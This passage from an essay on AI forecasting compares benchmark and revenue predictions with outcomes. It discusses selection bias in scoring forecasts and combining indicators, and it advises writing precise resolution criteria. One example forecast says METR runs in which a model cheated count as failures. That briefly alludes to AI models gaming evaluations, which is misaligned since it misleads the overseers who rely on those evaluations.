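| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
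| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with two almost exact, two too low and one too high. The forecasts of wider effects were less accurate. Public concern grew less than people expected, and revenue reached almost twice the forecast. Some of the revenue miss came from an out-of-date starting figure. But even with the correct figure of $6.4 billion, someone who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion, which was still far too low.

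So the supposed pattern doesn't hold in general. Forecast errors seem to depend at least as much on who made the forecast as on what it was about. The XPT's superforecasters were far too low on AI benchmarks, a crowd of AI enthusiasts came close, and the forecasts in *AI 2027* were too high. Superforecasters also don't underestimate all technology. In the XPT, their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50.

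The choice of cases can also make forecasts seem too low more often than they are. A record score can only rise, so a forecast that is too low may be proved wrong long before its deadline, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline arrives. The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's horizon both attracted attention before their deadlines. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored ten of her forecasts five months early, and forecasts that were too low will make up a larger share of the errors in any such early count than in the final one.

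The same problem affects a test of AI systems as forecasters. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to estimate the dates of scientific advances published after their training data ended. All six guessed too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 12.6. But the test could include only advances published by March 2026. It would therefore count a guess of 2029 for a discovery made in 2025, but leave out a guess of 2025 for a discovery nobody has made yet. Even an unbiased forecaster would appear to guess late on this test.

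The models also did poorly at predicting whether an advance would happen, and this failure is harder to explain away. They were right about half the time, while always answering no would have been right 57% of the time. They do much better on general questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between a team of the ten best AI forecasters and ten professionals. Cheap AI forecasts may therefore help predict politics or economics before they help predict the pace of research.

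To test fairly for a pattern, researchers would have to choose a list of questions in advance and wait for all of them to resolve, including the dull ones.

### Combining several indicators

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, based its earlier model mainly on METR's time horizon, which it considered the best single piece of evidence on when AI would automate coding. The model used the horizon to estimate how much compute, adjusted for better algorithms, an Automated Coder would need. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group added AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up coding as indicators. The forecast dates moved only slightly earlier, but the group felt somewhat more confident in them.

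How much confidence the extra indicators justify depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each of three indicators gives a date with a typical error of 12 months. The typical error of their average is

12 × √((1 + 2ρ)/3)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of the errors. If the errors are unrelated, this is 6.9 months. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 9.8 months, and with 0.8 it is 11.2, hardly better than using one indicator.

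The time horizon and the coding speed-up probably share some errors because both concern software. Both would mislead in the same direction if AI improved faster at writing code than at the rest of an engineer's job. Revenue is a more independent check because customers decide for themselves whether a tool is worth the price. But revenue can also grow because a company finds more customers for the same model.

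All three indicators also need a threshold for an Automated Coder, but nobody has seen one to calibrate against. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for the 80% horizon from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was then using, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 70 minutes, so reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.7 more doublings. At a constant four months each, that gives September 2029. His median of mid-2028 therefore seems to assume that the doublings will get faster, which no present indicator can confirm.

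Extra indicators may be most useful when they disagree. If the time horizon keeps doubling while the coding speed-up and revenue level off, the horizon has probably stopped reflecting useful work. A forecaster who averages the three into a single date would hide that disagreement.

### What to write down in advance

Many arguments about past forecasts come from details that nobody settled beforehand. On the MATH benchmark, the official best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, but a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% soon afterwards, almost 15 points higher. Whether the higher score counted depended on whether tools were allowed. The benchmark's designers had intended to rule out calculators, but a reader of Steinhardt's post found no such restriction in the Metaculus question.

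A forecast should therefore specify:

- **The target.** "AI that can do mathematics" is too vague. Cotra had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She thought by summer that the prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.
- **The instrument.** This includes the benchmark or data source, the harness, the number of attempts, and whether unreleased models count. Yudkowsky dropped the original olympiad challenge's demand for a publicly released system, because a model might have the ability without meeting it.
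- **The version.** If METR replaces its tasks or Epoch refits its index, the forecast should say which edition decides the result, and what happens if nobody publishes that edition any more.
- **The resolution rule.** Somebody has to decide, by a set date, from a named source. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that general AI exists by 2030. That rule is clear, but it turns a forecast about AI partly into one about Bostrom.

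For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that METR will have published an 80% time horizon above 16 hours for some model by 31 December 2027. METR's estimate would have to use the November 2026 task suite and count runs in which the model cheated as failures. If METR stopped using that suite, the question would be void. The forecaster should also record what a simple extrapolation of the trend predicts, because participants in the XPT failed to beat that method.
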